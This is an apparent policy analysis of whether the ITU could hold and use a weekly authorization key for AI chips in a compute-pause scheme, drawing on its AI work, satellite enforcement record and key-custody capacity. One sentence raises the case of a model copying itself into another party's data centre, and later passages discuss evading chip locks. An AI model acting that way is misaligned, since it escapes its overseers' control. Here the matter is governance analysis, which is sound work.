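Governments that quarrel over the ITU's role in the internet have mostly let it work on AI, probably because none of its AI work binds anyone. That work started in 2017 with AI for Good, a programme the ITU leads with over 50 UN partners to find practical uses for AI in fields such as health and farming. In 2025, more than 11,000 people from 169 countries attended the programme's Global Summit and a UN event on the information society.

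The Secretary-General described this work to the Council in ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). A 2025 review found over 100 AI activities across the organisation and over 40 staff who help run them. The ITU also counts over 470 AI standards and related publications, including some still in development. The Secretary-General mentions a request for more money, made in a separate paper, and asks the Council only to note the report's contents. The Council "heard updates" on AI at its spring session. Infocom reports that governments meeting in Doha approved financial plans for 2028 to 2031, but it is unclear how much extra money they include for AI.

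### What the staff and members do

| Kind of work | Examples | Practice in judging dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Convening | The summit; an online network of over 55,000 members; a working group of over 60 UN entities, which the ITU runs with UNESCO | Useful contacts, but no judgments |
| Training | Courses on AI governance; planned AI clubs for schools in five African countries | None |
| Writing standards | AI in telephone networks, image coding, security of AI agents | A little, through work on test methods |
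| Advising | Guidance for regulators; help with national AI strategies; support for a UN scientific panel | Some, at second hand |
| Deciding | Nothing on whether anybody may build or run an AI system | None |

Standards work comes closest to what a signer needs, because the people who write standards have to understand how AI systems fail. One ITU-T group is working on the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), including how to identify them and when to trust them. Another has a new standard on methods and metrics for monitoring AI, and a third is developing a benchmark for generative AI in telecommunications.

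But a signer has to judge a particular system within days, and a standard only describes how to test systems in general. A benchmark of whether a model can help run a phone network is also little evidence of whether the model would copy itself into someone else's data centre. Much of the expertise in the groups comes from engineers who work for companies and governments, so the ITU couldn't simply reassign them. The report describes no test of a frontier model (one of the most capable AI systems) for dangerous abilities.

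Two other activities sound more relevant to assessing warnings than they are. The 2025 review rated each of the ITU's AI activities for risk, among other things, but it did so to decide which to expand, keep or close. An academic advisory body is writing a report that will cover artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. That subject is close to Buterin's worry, but one report is far less than a standing ability to assess warnings.

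### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies also form the joint secretariat of two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly set up both in 2025 through Resolution 79/325. The ITU helped select the panel's 40 members, whom the Assembly approved in February 2026. AP (2026) reported that only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and quoted António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, as saying that the panel would give every country "rigorous, independent scientific insight", whatever its technical capacity.

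The panel first met online on 3 March. The organisers scheduled the first Dialogue for 6 and 7 July in Geneva, alongside the AI for Good summit, and expected the panel to present its first annual report there. Neither the report nor the Dialogue could impose rules. Under Resolution 79/325, the panel is to summarise existing research without prescribing policy, and the Dialogue is a place for discussion. The resolution also limits both to non-military AI, which excludes the danger that worries Buterin most.

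An annual summary would be of little use in the week of an emergency, when a signer needs to know about a particular system. But the ITU's staff have worked with the panel's leaders as part of the secretariat, and would know which experts to call. The panel might help more before an emergency, by advising on how to word the condition for refusing to sign, since governments could spend a year on that. The United States, which has the most chips, voted against the panel, so the panel's advice would be harder to use there.

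A signer would have to rely on outsiders for the judgment itself. National institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute test advanced models, as do a few independent groups and the developers. But an institute answers to its government, a developer loses money if the result is bad, and an independent group sees only what the developer lets it see. The ITU could sign agreements in advance with institutes in several countries that include the right to receive a serious warning at the same time as their own governments.

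The ITU would also need a small permanent team to read the warnings, ask for missing results and notice a badly designed test. A fixed rule for refusing to sign would make the team's work much easier. The ITU could probably hire such a team within a year or two, if it could compete with AI companies on pay. That would address its inexperience, but its lack of a mandate is harder to fix.

### The mandate from Bucharest to Doha

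The ITU adopted its first resolution specifically on AI in 2022, according to Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary*. It has since adopted two more at its sector conferences and reopened the 2022 resolution in Doha.

| Text | What it authorizes | Mentions of safety or compute |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 214, Bucharest, 2022 | Studies, information-sharing and training on AI related to telecommunications | Neither |
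| Resolution 101, New Delhi, 2024 | Voluntary standards on AI in telecommunications | No compute; "safe" only in the title of a UN resolution it cites |
| Resolution 91, Baku, 2025 | Technical assistance and training, mainly for developing countries | Neither, in the ITU's account of the work under it |
| Agreement in Doha, 2026 | AI standards, secure and interoperable use, skills for developing countries | Neither, in the ITU's public summary |

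The ITU's *Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* confines the ITU's AI work to its "mandate and core competencies". It directs the Secretary-General to focus on networks that can support AI and on AI that makes networks more efficient. It also notes that other bodies, such as UNESCO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), are working on principles for AI. The resolution tells the ITU to foster conditions for deploying AI, whereas a signer would have to be ready to restrict deployment.

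The text merged a proposal from the United States and Canada with a European one, according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion piece by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski. The title of the European proposal, CEPT's *Draft New Resolution [EUR-2]* (2022), refers to AI "in support of telecommunications". So the governments that now want tight limits on the ITU helped to write its AI mandate and made it narrow.

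Two years later, ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024) told the standards groups to continue applying AI to telecommunications, with attention to matters such as reliability, energy, security and trustworthiness. With help from India, Malaysia and Iran, China led an Asia-Pacific proposal that went further. APT's *New Res (AI)* called for standards "to ensure Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness" in telecommunications. Its title starts with the same words as Resolution 101's, so it may have been an earlier version of that resolution, but the APT published it on a website for the 2025 development conference. If it was a rival text for New Delhi, members kept the reference to trustworthiness and dropped the one to safety. Either way, the proposal was about AI in telecommunications, which is far short of power over the chips that train frontier models.

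The resolution adopted in Baku came from Egypt. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* reports more than ten days of negotiations over technical assistance, in 12 formal sessions. ITU's *New resolution on AI Technologies in Telecommunication Development* (2025) shows that a draft was still changing on 26 November 2025. The ITU's work under this resolution includes using AI to plan networks, making digital infrastructure more affordable, and providing a chatbot that answers questions about it.

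#### The American proposal for Doha

The Doha conference received six proposals to revise Resolution 214. Rutkowski describes five of them as modest: those from the African, European and Arab groups, one from Australia, and a joint proposal from China, India and Viet Nam. The United States proposed bigger changes. According to CircleID, its proposal would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns, and barred the ITU from work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics. Under such a ban, the ITU would clearly violate its members' instructions if it signed authorizations for AI chips.

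The ITU's closing announcement, carried by IT-Online, still uses "artificial intelligence", which suggests that the United States didn't get the new name it wanted for AI. The ITU also promises "secure and interoperable use" of AI, but "secure" in this setting usually means protected against attackers, so the phrase shouldn't be read as a mandate to judge whether an AI system is itself dangerous. It won't be clear whether members accepted any part of the proposed ban on governance work until the ITU publishes the resolution.

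The ITU's work originally concerned international telecommunications, but since 1998 it has expanded to information technology and more studies of the internet, according to the Internet Society. A supporter of a larger role could argue that AI safety might be added in the same way, one resolution at a time. But there is no sign of a gradual move towards control of computing. Every AI text so far is tied to telecommunications, and so are the binding rules that HILL's *Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) asked for. The programme's shared platform for researchers, the AI for Good Sandbox, does involve compute, but its purpose is to give people more of it.

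### Sponsors and the Birhane keynote

Critics also worry that AI for Good depends on the companies a signer might have to stop. Companies sponsor the summit, and some work with the ITU on particular projects. Google's charity, Google.org, and a foundation set up by the musician will.i.am are partners in the teacher training and school clubs planned for Africa. Deloitte, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, worked with the ITU on its 2025 report about AI's effects on society. Governments also pay for part of the work. Japan, for example, funded workshops in Asia that trained 253 people from 16 countries. The ITU's report to the Council doesn't break down the cost, so the companies' share is hard to estimate.

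Google trains frontier models on large numbers of AI chips, so a refusal to sign would stop most of its AI business. The same Secretary-General could thank the company for its support at the summit in July and decide whether to halt its machines in August. That support could influence the decision without a bribe, because people who run a programme that is short of money learn not to annoy those who might fund it.

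The 2025 summit gave critics an example of what they fear. Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, gave a keynote on AI for social good. She wrote afterwards that the organizers reviewed her slides with her about two hours before the talk and made her choose between cutting material and cancelling. By her account, the cuts included mentions of Israel and Palestine, the word "genocide", and a slide accusing Meta of illegally downloading material to train AI. The ITU told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that all speakers were welcome to share their personal views on technology's role in society, but it did not deny asking for the cuts.

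It isn't known whether any company or government requested them. If Birhane's account is right, the organizers probably acted on their own guess about who might take offence, which at a UN event could include governments as well as sponsors. This is weak evidence that companies control the ITU, but it does suggest that its staff will give up some candour to avoid a row, and a refusal to sign would cause a far bigger row than a slide. Members could remove the financial pressure by paying for the signer's work from their own contributions and barring its staff from raising sponsorship, but the staff might still be too cautious.

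### Confidence among states without chips

Defenders of AI for Good can fairly say that focusing on its sponsors overlooks most of its work. The ITU and the UN's food agency are building a free AI advice service for small farmers in Lesotho. The first session of the ITU's course on AI governance had participants from 33 countries, and the ITU has mapped where people in another group of 33 countries can't receive disaster alerts by phone. For many governments without an AI industry, the ITU may be one of the few international bodies to have helped them with AI.

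That could matter a lot in a pause. A health ministry in West Africa that lost its AI service would want to know who had decided this and why. It would probably accept the answer more readily from an organisation that had trained its staff than from the US government or a company in California. These states also hold many of the Council's seats, so any rule for signing would need their support.

However, the ITU earned governments' confidence by bringing AI to people. A pause would take much of that AI away, possibly including the farmers' advice service if it ran on industrial hardware, and governments might feel betrayed by the ITU. Their confidence also wouldn't be enough to get the hardware built.

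### Where governments took advanced AI in 2026

The countries that make or design AI chips could discuss advanced AI in several forums in 2026. At a February summit in New Delhi, delegates from dozens of countries prepared a statement on how humanity should handle the technology, according to Common Dreams (2026). The UN's Global Dialogue was open to every member state. Like the ITU, these forums include many countries with few chips and cannot order a company to stop anything.

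In September the United States and China chose a much smaller forum for discussing AI. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In a statement the next day, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two countries were due to hold their next exchange by November.

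The United States is willing to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, even with its main rival. It objected to a UN panel of scientists and tried to keep the ITU out of AI governance, but it accepted talks with China, in which no other country has a vote. China has been more willing to use the UN and the ITU, but it joined these talks too. Both governments may find it easier to discuss sensitive systems with one other party than with 193.

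The dialogue between Washington and Beijing gives other countries no voice, has no power to switch off chips, and could stop the next time the two fall out over trade or Taiwan. But if it works as announced, the two governments would be the first to learn of a serious AI incident. A signer in Geneva would need both to agree to notify it immediately. Otherwise, it could authorize another week of computing while they were already discussing an emergency.

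## What the ITU's record with radio and satellites shows about enforcement

The ITU has long overseen rules, dating from 1906, for transmitters whose signals cross borders. It has never authorized computers, and this is its closest existing work to a signer's job. Its Radio Regulations Board publicly reports what happens when a government ignores the rules.

### How a satellite gets into the register

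Two transmitters on the same frequency in the same area can drown each other out, so a satellite operator wants other countries to keep clear of its frequencies. It gets that protection in five steps.

1. Filing. A company can't apply to the ITU itself. A government files for it, and describes the orbit, the frequencies and the area the satellite will serve.
2. Examination. The Radiocommunication Bureau, the ITU's radio staff, checks the filing against the Radio Regulations and publishes it.
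3. Coordination. Governments whose own systems might suffer interference object, and engineers from both sides negotiate changes to power, beams or frequencies. In most bands the earlier filing has priority.
4. Recording. The government notifies the ITU of the final details, the Bureau checks them again, and the frequency assignment (a government's permission for a station to use a frequency) enters the Master International Frequency Register. It lapses if no satellite uses it by a deadline.
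5. Recognition. Other governments must take the recorded assignment into account when they choose frequencies for their own stations. A latecomer that causes interference has to end it.

ITU recognition is worth a lot of money, because few investors would pay for a satellite whose signal a neighbour could legally drown out. But an unregistered satellite can transmit as well as a registered one, and the ITU can't switch either one off.

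National governments, not the ITU, license the equipment on the ground. Under the Radio Regulations, no private person or company may operate a transmitter without a licence from the government of the country concerned. That government decides who gets a licence and what happens to people who transmit without one.

The Bureau and the Board seem to do this work impartially. The war in the Gulf put Iran at risk of missing its chance to object to other countries' filings. At Iran's request, the Board told the Bureau to treat Iran as having objected to every filing from 28 February 2026 that might affect it. By July Iran was sending its own objections again, according to ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026), and the Board told the Bureau to drop the measure if Iran no longer needed it. At the same meeting the Board rejected two Iranian complaints, about the programmes of the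 satellite channel Iran International and about war damage to Iran's networks, as outside its mandate.

The staff do less well on speed. The Bureau has four months to publish a request for coordination. ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) show that it was taking 14 months in March 2026, although the delay had been shrinking since the previous May. The Director of the Bureau blamed a backlog and had worried about a hiring freeze. The Council has since decided to strengthen the department for two years.

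### Paper satellites

Priority by date rewards governments for filing early, and a filing costs far less than a satellite. In the late 1980s Tonga, a Pacific kingdom with no satellites, filed for 16 positions in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. After other operators protested, it settled for six, and it rented positions to foreign companies. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites, far more than anyone has ever launched. People in the industry call satellites that exist only in a filing "paper satellites". They do harm because a later operator that has the money and means to launch may have to negotiate around a system that nobody will build.

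Governments tightened the rules in stages. A filing country must now give details such as the satellite's manufacturer and launch provider. It normally has seven years from its filing to bring the frequencies into use, which in geostationary orbit requires keeping a working satellite in position for 90 days in a row. Under these rules, an operator could still secure the rights for a constellation of thousands of satellites by launching just one. A radio conference closed this loophole in 2019 by setting deployment milestones. Counting from the seven-year deadline, an operator must have 10% of its constellation in orbit after two years, 50% after five and all of it after seven. If it misses a milestone, its registered constellation is reduced in size.

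The Board applied these rules quite strictly in July 2026:

- Australia wanted two more years for a position it had reserved for the satellite Optus-11, whose parts were arriving late. The Board refused. The operator had chosen a new and unproven design, so it had accepted the risk of delay.
- Italy wanted six more months for two entries that serve its military satellites. The Board asked for proof that the satellites would have been ready without the events Italy blamed, which included a factory fire and the war in Ukraine. Despite the freedom that the ITU's treaties leave to military radio, Italy's armed forces evidently value a place in the register enough to ask for an extension.
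- Liechtenstein had missed the 50% milestone for a constellation called 3ECOM-1 after a rocket failed in January. The Board suspended the deadline until its next meeting and asked for more evidence. On 3 November Space Intel Report wrote that the ITU had extended a deadline for the broadband company Open Cosmos but cut its constellation by half. This appears to be the same system.
- China hadn't answered when the Bureau asked which satellite was using an entry called BLMIT-1. After two reminders without a reply, the Board ordered the Bureau to delete the entry.

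The Chinese case shows that the ITU will remove a major power's entry, though China may no longer have needed this one, since it didn't defend it. The procedure is still a good one because the ITU can ask for evidence, set a deadline, and withdraw a benefit if no evidence arrives, all without the government's cooperation.

For the Doha conference, the United States proposed a new resolution on "transparency, predictability, and efficiency" in processing filings, according to ITU's *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026). It is unclear whether the conference adopted it. In April, the United States had also sent the Council comments on a draft methodology for satellite filings. Saudi Arabia and four other countries sent the same Council session a paper about fees and delays, according to ITU.

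The other American proposals for Doha were more conservative. On the last day for proposing treaty amendments, the United States asked the conference to leave the Constitution and the Convention unchanged. It later asked for no change to Resolution 119, under which the Board can publish disputes on its website. Together these proposals suggest that the United States wants a more efficient register without a more powerful ITU. That is a reasonable aim for the country with the largest satellite industry, but it gives little reason to expect that the ITU will get new powers over equipment.

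### Starlink in Iran

Starlink is SpaceX's satellite internet service, which customers connect to through a small dish called a terminal. Iran has never licensed the service, but smugglers have brought in an estimated 50,000 terminals, and protesters used them in January 2026 while the authorities blocked other communications, according to *Russia, Iran accuse Elon Musk's Starlink of violating international law* (Tirone, 2026).

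Iran had first complained to the Board almost three years earlier. It argued that any terminal in Iran needs an Iranian licence, that these terminals had none, and that somebody must therefore switch them off. It directed the complaint mainly at Norway, which had filed the satellites with the ITU on behalf of itself and the United States. Iran relied on Resolution 22 of the 2019 radio conference, which requires a filing country, "to the extent practicable", to limit terminals to those that the local government has licensed. If a government reports unlicensed terminals, the filing country must cooperate as far as it can to solve the problem.

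The Board considered the complaint at eleven meetings in a row. The table draws on ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic* and, for July 2026, on the Board's summary of decisions.

| Meeting | Response of Norway and the United States | Decision of the Board |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | None recorded | Reminds governments of the rules and asks Iran for details |
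| Mid-2023 | Norway doesn't answer a letter | Sends Norway another letter |
| October 2023 | A first reply | Requests immediate action to disable the terminals |
| March 2024 | Checking the location of every terminal isn't practicable | Urges both to disable the terminals |
| June 2024 | SpaceX doesn't sell or activate terminals in Iran | Strongly urges both to disable the terminals |
| November 2024 | No explanation of why SpaceX can't disable them all | Expresses grave concern at the lack of progress |
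| March 2025 | Iran has given no evidence of unlicensed terminals | Finds that there is evidence and urges Norway to act |
| July 2025 | The United States rejects the Board's reading of Resolution 22 | Holds to its reading and urges Norway again |
| November 2025 | Norway won't compel SpaceX without an explicit rule | Strongly urges Norway and orders publication of the case |
| March 2026 | Norway doesn't reply; the United States says the Board is exceeding its mandate | Finds Norway in breach, but finds no power to suspend its frequencies |
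| July 2026 | Neither replies | Repeats the decisions of March |

Much of the argument was about whether SpaceX could find and disable the terminals in Iran. It had disabled every terminal that Iran identified, but Iran said it couldn't find the rest because they are small and the country is large and mountainous. The United States said an operator couldn't practicably verify every terminal's location. The Board reasonably replied that users in Iran saw a warning in English and Persian, so the system seemed able to detect where they were. SpaceX had also cut off terminals by location in other countries, and in 2025 it disabled more than 2,500 in one area, apparently around suspected scam centres in Myanmar.

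The legal argument was closer. Resolution 22 doesn't say that an operator must locate and disable terminals. The Board held that the duty was implied, because the 2019 conference had not limited the means of ending unlicensed transmissions. Norway replied that interpreting the conference's intentions was not the Board's role. Its position is defensible, since a government that orders a company to cut off thousands of users needs a firm legal basis. But the Board's reading fits the resolution's purpose better. On Norway's reading, nobody would have to help a country until it had found every smuggled dish, when it would have little need for help.

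Norway and the United States may also have had a reason that they didn't press before the Board. Switching off Starlink would have helped the Iranian government silence protesters, and many people would think that a good reason to ignore the ruling. The case is therefore a better test of what the ITU can do when governments think it is wrong than of whether they obey it when they think it is right. A signer that stopped the chips against Washington's wishes would face the same situation.

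The rulings changed very little in practice. The Board found no sign that SpaceX had tried to disable all the terminals in Iran. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) describes a January 2026 letter in which Iran's ambassador in Geneva told the Secretary-General that "terrorist groups" were using the terminals to coordinate sabotage. Tehran Times' *Iran protests Norway's inaction over unauthorized Starlink operations* reports that Iran summoned the Norwegian ambassador after the March ruling.

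Iran got further by interfering with the signals itself. An Iranian official claimed that Iran's equipment had disrupted about 80% of Starlink's data packets during unrest in December, according to Tehran Times' *Iran develops countermeasures against Starlink*. He had strong reason to exaggerate, but the claim shows that Iran now hopes to stop Starlink through interference. Uganda had illegal terminals switched off within 24 hours, according to a January 2026 headline in Space Intel Report. The rule on licences was the same in both countries, so the outcome seems to have depended on whether SpaceX and the governments behind it wanted to help.

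The Board will report the problem to the 2027 radio conference in Shanghai, which could adopt an explicit duty to disable terminals or give the Board a penalty it can impose. It is unclear whether the Board's October 2026 meeting changed anything. The Board that takes over in 2027 will include an American, Jennifer Warren, according to Business News This Week. She should have to recuse herself from this case.

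### Satellite navigation in the Baltic

The Board has had no more success against a government that interferes on purpose. A satellite navigation receiver, such as the one in a phone or a ship, works out its position from very faint signals. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise, while a spoofer sends imitations that make the receiver report a false position. Spoofing can be more dangerous because the user may not notice it.

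Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania brought a joint complaint about such interference to the Board's March 2026 meeting. Lithuania and Russia had already met to discuss the problem. In July Lithuania reported that it still regularly detected jamming and spoofing, that the disruption was growing on land and at sea, and that mobile phone networks near the border with Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast, were also affected. Russia had not answered Lithuania's reports.

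The Board urged Russia to prevent any transmission that could affect navigation receivers in Lithuania, and to act on Lithuania's reports. It offered the Bureau's help with another meeting and ordered the new information published online. It did nothing more, and it had no power to fine or suspend Russia. Russia is presumably jamming to throw off drones and missiles that steer by satellite, and a successful strike would harm it much more than a reprimand from the Board.

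At the same July meeting, Russia complained that deliberate transmissions from Ukraine had been disrupting television and other channels on its Yamal 402 satellite since January 2025. The Board urged Ukraine to follow the rules as well, as an impartial body should. The complaints from both sides suggest why the Board has so little influence in a war, when each side may gain more from interference than it loses.

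In January 2025, de Selding argued in *On Starlink in Iran & Russia jamming of European satellites* that disputes like these showed why the ITU would struggle to also regulate space debris and the risk of satellite collisions. AI chips are further from the ITU's experience than satellites are, and governments would probably fight harder over them.

In some cases, the interference stops. Britain had complained of interference on a shortwave frequency that the BBC uses. China monitored the frequency and heard only the BBC. Britain checked it daily from 26 March 2026 and heard no interference either, and in July the Board thanked both countries. France told the Board in March that interference with one of its satellites had stopped before the Board had discussed the complaint. The prospect of a public hearing may have helped in both cases, though the interference may also have ended for unrelated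 reasons.

### Why governments mostly follow the radio rules

Most countries follow the Radio Regulations most of the time, although the ITU can't force them to. A country that ignores them usually disrupts its own signals as well as its neighbour's, and the neighbour can retaliate. Airlines, phone companies and navies all need frequencies free of interference, so they have a reason to want their own governments to cooperate.

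The rules work less well when a country gains by breaking them, even if it is neither at war nor a superpower. Italy has disturbed its neighbours' FM radio for years by letting stations use frequencies that it hasn't coordinated with them. It says it wants a fairer share of the spectrum, and removing those stations would presumably hurt Italian broadcasters. In July 2026 the Board said it was deeply disappointed by the glaring lack of progress, and reminded Italy that a dispute with the European Commission didn't excuse it from its ITU obligations. If the ITU can't persuade a friendly European government to move some radio stations, it's hard to see how persuasion would stop a government from training a valuable AI system.

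A government that evaded a compute pause might gain far more than Italy does. It could keep developing AI while its rivals paused, and the evasion wouldn't damage its own machines. It would still suffer in any catastrophe, but it might think the danger small or trust itself to handle it. The mutual harm that leads most radio users to follow the rules would therefore be a weaker deterrent, or would come too late to deter evasion.

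Buterin's scheme tries to avoid depending on goodwill, which makes the Starlink case less discouraging than it looks. The Board failed because it needed Norway to give an order and SpaceX to carry it out, and the terminals stayed on as long as neither acted. A chip that needs an authorization stops when nobody acts. If Starlink terminals had needed a weekly signature from the Board, Norway's inaction wouldn't have mattered. But with an all-or-nothing signature, the Board could have enforced its ruling in Iran only by cutting off every Starlink customer in the world.

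The Board's willingness to rule against powerful governments also counts in the ITU's favour. Its twelve part-time experts sided with Iran, a government with few friends, and told the United States and Norway for more than two years that they were wrong. The Board was hardly following the mood of the ITU's members, whose Council condemned Iran over its attacks in the Gulf five weeks after the Board found Norway in breach in March 2026. Still, the ruling had few consequences for anyone, and it's easier to stand up to governments by letter than when most of the world's AI computing is at stake. The United States replied that the Board was exceeding its mandate, and a signer should expect the same reply if it refused to sign.

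### Inspection and penalties

The lock works only on machines that have it. Someone would have to check that factories install it, that owners haven't disabled it, and that no government is secretly building data centres with chips that never had one. The ITU's radio work is poor preparation for this. Harmful interference shows up on the victim's receiver, and engineers can often trace its source, but a data centre full of unlocked chips doesn't disturb anyone's signals.

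The ITU also has little experience investigating violations itself. In the Starlink case, the Board relied on Iran's measurements and on public reports of SpaceX's actions elsewhere. Lithuania had to document the jamming, and Britain and China did their own monitoring. Governments supply such evidence because the violations harm them, but during a pause, those harmed by evasion might not learn of it until the evader had finished training its system.

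The ITU's penalties wouldn't carry over to chips either. It can delete a register entry or shrink a constellation because its recognition is valuable. But an all-or-nothing signature can't be withheld from one offender, and an offender with unlocked chips wouldn't need it anyway. During a pause, the ITU would already be using its only penalty, withholding the signature, against everyone who obeyed.

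The ITU could do better at a more modest job, such as keeping a register of chips. Governments could file the locations of large data centres and the serial numbers of their chips, and the Bureau could check the filings for gaps, chase late replies and publish the results, as it does for satellites. The ITU could also bring engineers together to agree on the format of the signature. Its record supports giving it this work, if it gets enough staff to avoid another 14-month queue. But the register would list only what governments chose to declare, so the scheme would still need inspectors from elsewhere, perhaps from the IAEA-style agency that Belfield and others have proposed.

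## Keeping the key and signing every week

The ITU's best technical credential for the job of signer is X.509, a standard that almost everyone who uses the internet relies on. It sets the format of the certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. ITU-T's predecessor first published it in 1988.

A certificate is a small file that ties a name, such as a bank's web address, to a public key. An organisation called a certificate authority checks that the bank controls the address and signs the file with its secret key. To verify that authority, the browser looks for another certificate, signed by a more senior authority. The chain ends at a root, an authority whose public key came with the browser or the operating system. The browser accepts the site if every signature in the chain is valid and no certificate has expired.

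A chain of trust could also help with lost keys in Buterin's scheme. If the chip stored a root key instead of the key used for weekly signatures, the ITU could keep the root's secret key in a vault and take it out a few times a year to certify a new signing key. Losing the signing key would then require an emergency trip to the vault instead of stopping the chips permanently, though the root key itself would still be irreplaceable. X.509 also lets an authority revoke a certificate early, but a chip's owner could block the revocation, so certificates that expire after a few months would be safer.

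### Writing the standard and running an authority

The ITU wrote the X.509 certificate format, but it doesn't issue the certificates that websites use. Companies and non-profit organisations issue them, and browser makers decide which root certificates to trust. The IETF wrote the version of X.509 that the internet uses.

Running an authority takes different skills. In 2011, for example, intruders got into the systems of the Dutch company DigiNotar and issued themselves certificates for Google and other sites, which somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Browsers accepted the false certificates because their format and signatures were correct. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

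The ITU's best reason to run its own root would be to secure telephone signalling, the messages that networks exchange to connect calls and deliver texts. The older protocols do little to check who sent a message, and criminals exploit this to intercept the codes that banks send by text. ITU-T Recommendation Q.3057, from 2020, sets requirements for networks that can prove their identity to each other. Somebody would have to run the authorities at the top of such a system, and the ITU is an obvious candidate because it already assigns country codes.

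It is unclear whether governments ever agreed to this or how far any trial went. The ITU's *Report by the Chair of the Standing Committee on Administration and Management* (2026) covers 90 documents on the organisation's money, staff and systems. It discusses the registry of international freephone numbers but mentions no root of trust. This suggests the ITU isn't running a root on a large scale, but the report might have left out a small pilot.

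The freephone registry is a modest success, with steady fees of about CHF 235,000 a year since 2018. The ITU was also registrar for the numbers that identify issuers of telephone charge cards, but it gave up that role when demand fell and the fees no longer covered the cost. That was sensible for a declining service, but a signer couldn't give up its key just because the work had become a nuisance.

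### Computing power networks

ITU-T also has standards on "computing power networks", which are less related to AI chips than they sound. Y.2501, the framework it adopted in 2021, describes a network that connects data centres so that a task can run wherever there is spare capacity. Each site reports its available computing and storage to a control system, which uses these reports and the state of the network to choose where to run the task. For example, a video company in a crowded city could have its work done in a province with cheap electricity. Chinese telephone companies have promoted the idea most.

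A network like this would have data on how much computing its members offer and where, which might help somebody compile a register of chips, but it would cover only sites that choose to join. It also allocates work rather than licensing hardware, so if the control system failed, each data centre could still run whatever its owner gave it. The standards would be little help in designing a lock inside a chip.

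### What it takes to guard a key

ICANN probably has more relevant experience than the ITU. Since 2010 it has kept the domain name system's master key, which lets computers check that information about an internet address is authentic. It keeps copies in safes on opposite coasts of the United States, inside hardware security modules, which are boxes that sign messages without revealing the key and erase it if somebody breaks in. At least three of seven outside volunteers must be present to activate a module. ICANN streams each signing ceremony online, and outside auditors check the procedure.

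These ceremonies take place about four times a year, and each normally produces enough signatures for three months. In February 2020 a safe wouldn't open, which delayed the ceremony by a few days, but ICANN still had signatures in stock, so internet users weren't affected. In April 2020, when the pandemic had stopped most travel, ICANN produced enough signatures for nine months. A weekly signer couldn't keep a stock like that without weakening its power to refuse, because anyone who stole the stock could use it during a pause in signing.

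The table sets the main requirements for weekly signing against evidence about the ITU, mostly from the committee's report of May 2026.

| Requirement | Purpose | Evidence about the ITU |
|---|---|---|
| Protected key hardware | Lets staff sign without ever seeing the key | No sign of any; its satellite software runs on outdated servers |
| Several staff who must act together | Stops one person from signing alone | Rules on who may approve what were still under review |
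| A second site | Keeps signing possible after a fire or a blockade | Continuity plans are mainly about meetings and building work |
| Backups | Prevent permanent loss of the key | Advisers found its computer systems fragmented |
| Independent audit | Shows outsiders that staff follow the procedure | An audit of cyber issues was planned |
| Incident response | Limits the damage from an intrusion | Managers were still developing a joint approach to data, AI and cybersecurity |
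| Knowledge of chip security | Lets the signer notice that a lock is weak | Members' engineers know certificates well; its own staff's knowledge of chips is unclear |

A committee of outside experts that advises on the ITU's management found better financial discipline but recommended mapping which systems run in the cloud and which run on the ITU's own servers. An organisation should know where its systems run before it takes on a secret that intelligence services would want to steal. The Deputy Secretary-General acknowledged that the ITU's risk management framework lacked maturity and said that managers had hired the consultancy EY to review it. One councillor worried that the ITU had not yet put its risk management policy into practice.

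The ITU has been making up for past neglect. Councillors asked why some audit recommendations from 2017 were still open, and the secretariat said it would ask the external auditor to close all but four of the older ones. The ITU's investigators, only one of whom was permanent, handled 76 matters in 2025. They completed 12 investigations, six of which confirmed the allegations, and recorded one case of interference with their independence.

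Between June 2025 and April 2026 the ITU also registered four complaints about elected officials. It had closed two and was still reviewing the other two when the chair of the Council reported on them. An anonymous, unproven complaint does not establish guilt, but a signer would need a rule that takes effect within days and says who acts when an official with access to the key is under investigation.

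In 2019 intruders got into dozens of servers at UN offices in Geneva and Vienna, and the UN kept this quiet until journalists obtained an internal report. It is unclear whether the ITU has had a comparable break-in. Its key would attract much more capable attackers than most UN records do, and some of them would probably work for governments with seats on the Council.

These weaknesses needn't disqualify the ITU, because it could build a new signing room with no connection to its email or satellite databases. It could also get help from the UN International Computing Centre, which already works on its systems. But the people running the room would still depend on the ITU's management for pay, discipline and security checks. They would also need permanent posts, because a weekly duty with no end date is clearly staff work. The ITU's planned policy would limit consultants to short assignments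 and keep them out of such work.

### Geneva and the Swiss host state

The ITU's headquarters are in Geneva, so a signer there would depend on Switzerland for electricity, police protection and visas for foreign staff. The ITU's immunity should keep a Swiss court from ordering a signature, but it doesn't guarantee the electricity supply. The ITU also depends on the Swiss government's goodwill for its buildings. Switzerland lends it money for them and has waived two years of repayments so that the ITU can keep working during construction.

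The ITU plans to demolish one of its three Geneva buildings and replace it. The noisiest work should last from October 2028 to August 2029, while staff share desks in the other two buildings and work partly from home. That would be a bad time to start guarding a key, but the chips are unlikely to need a signature before 2032. The ITU was still designing the new building in 2026, so it could add a secure room at fairly low cost. Governments sponsor parts of the project, so other members would want to know who paid for the room and who built it.

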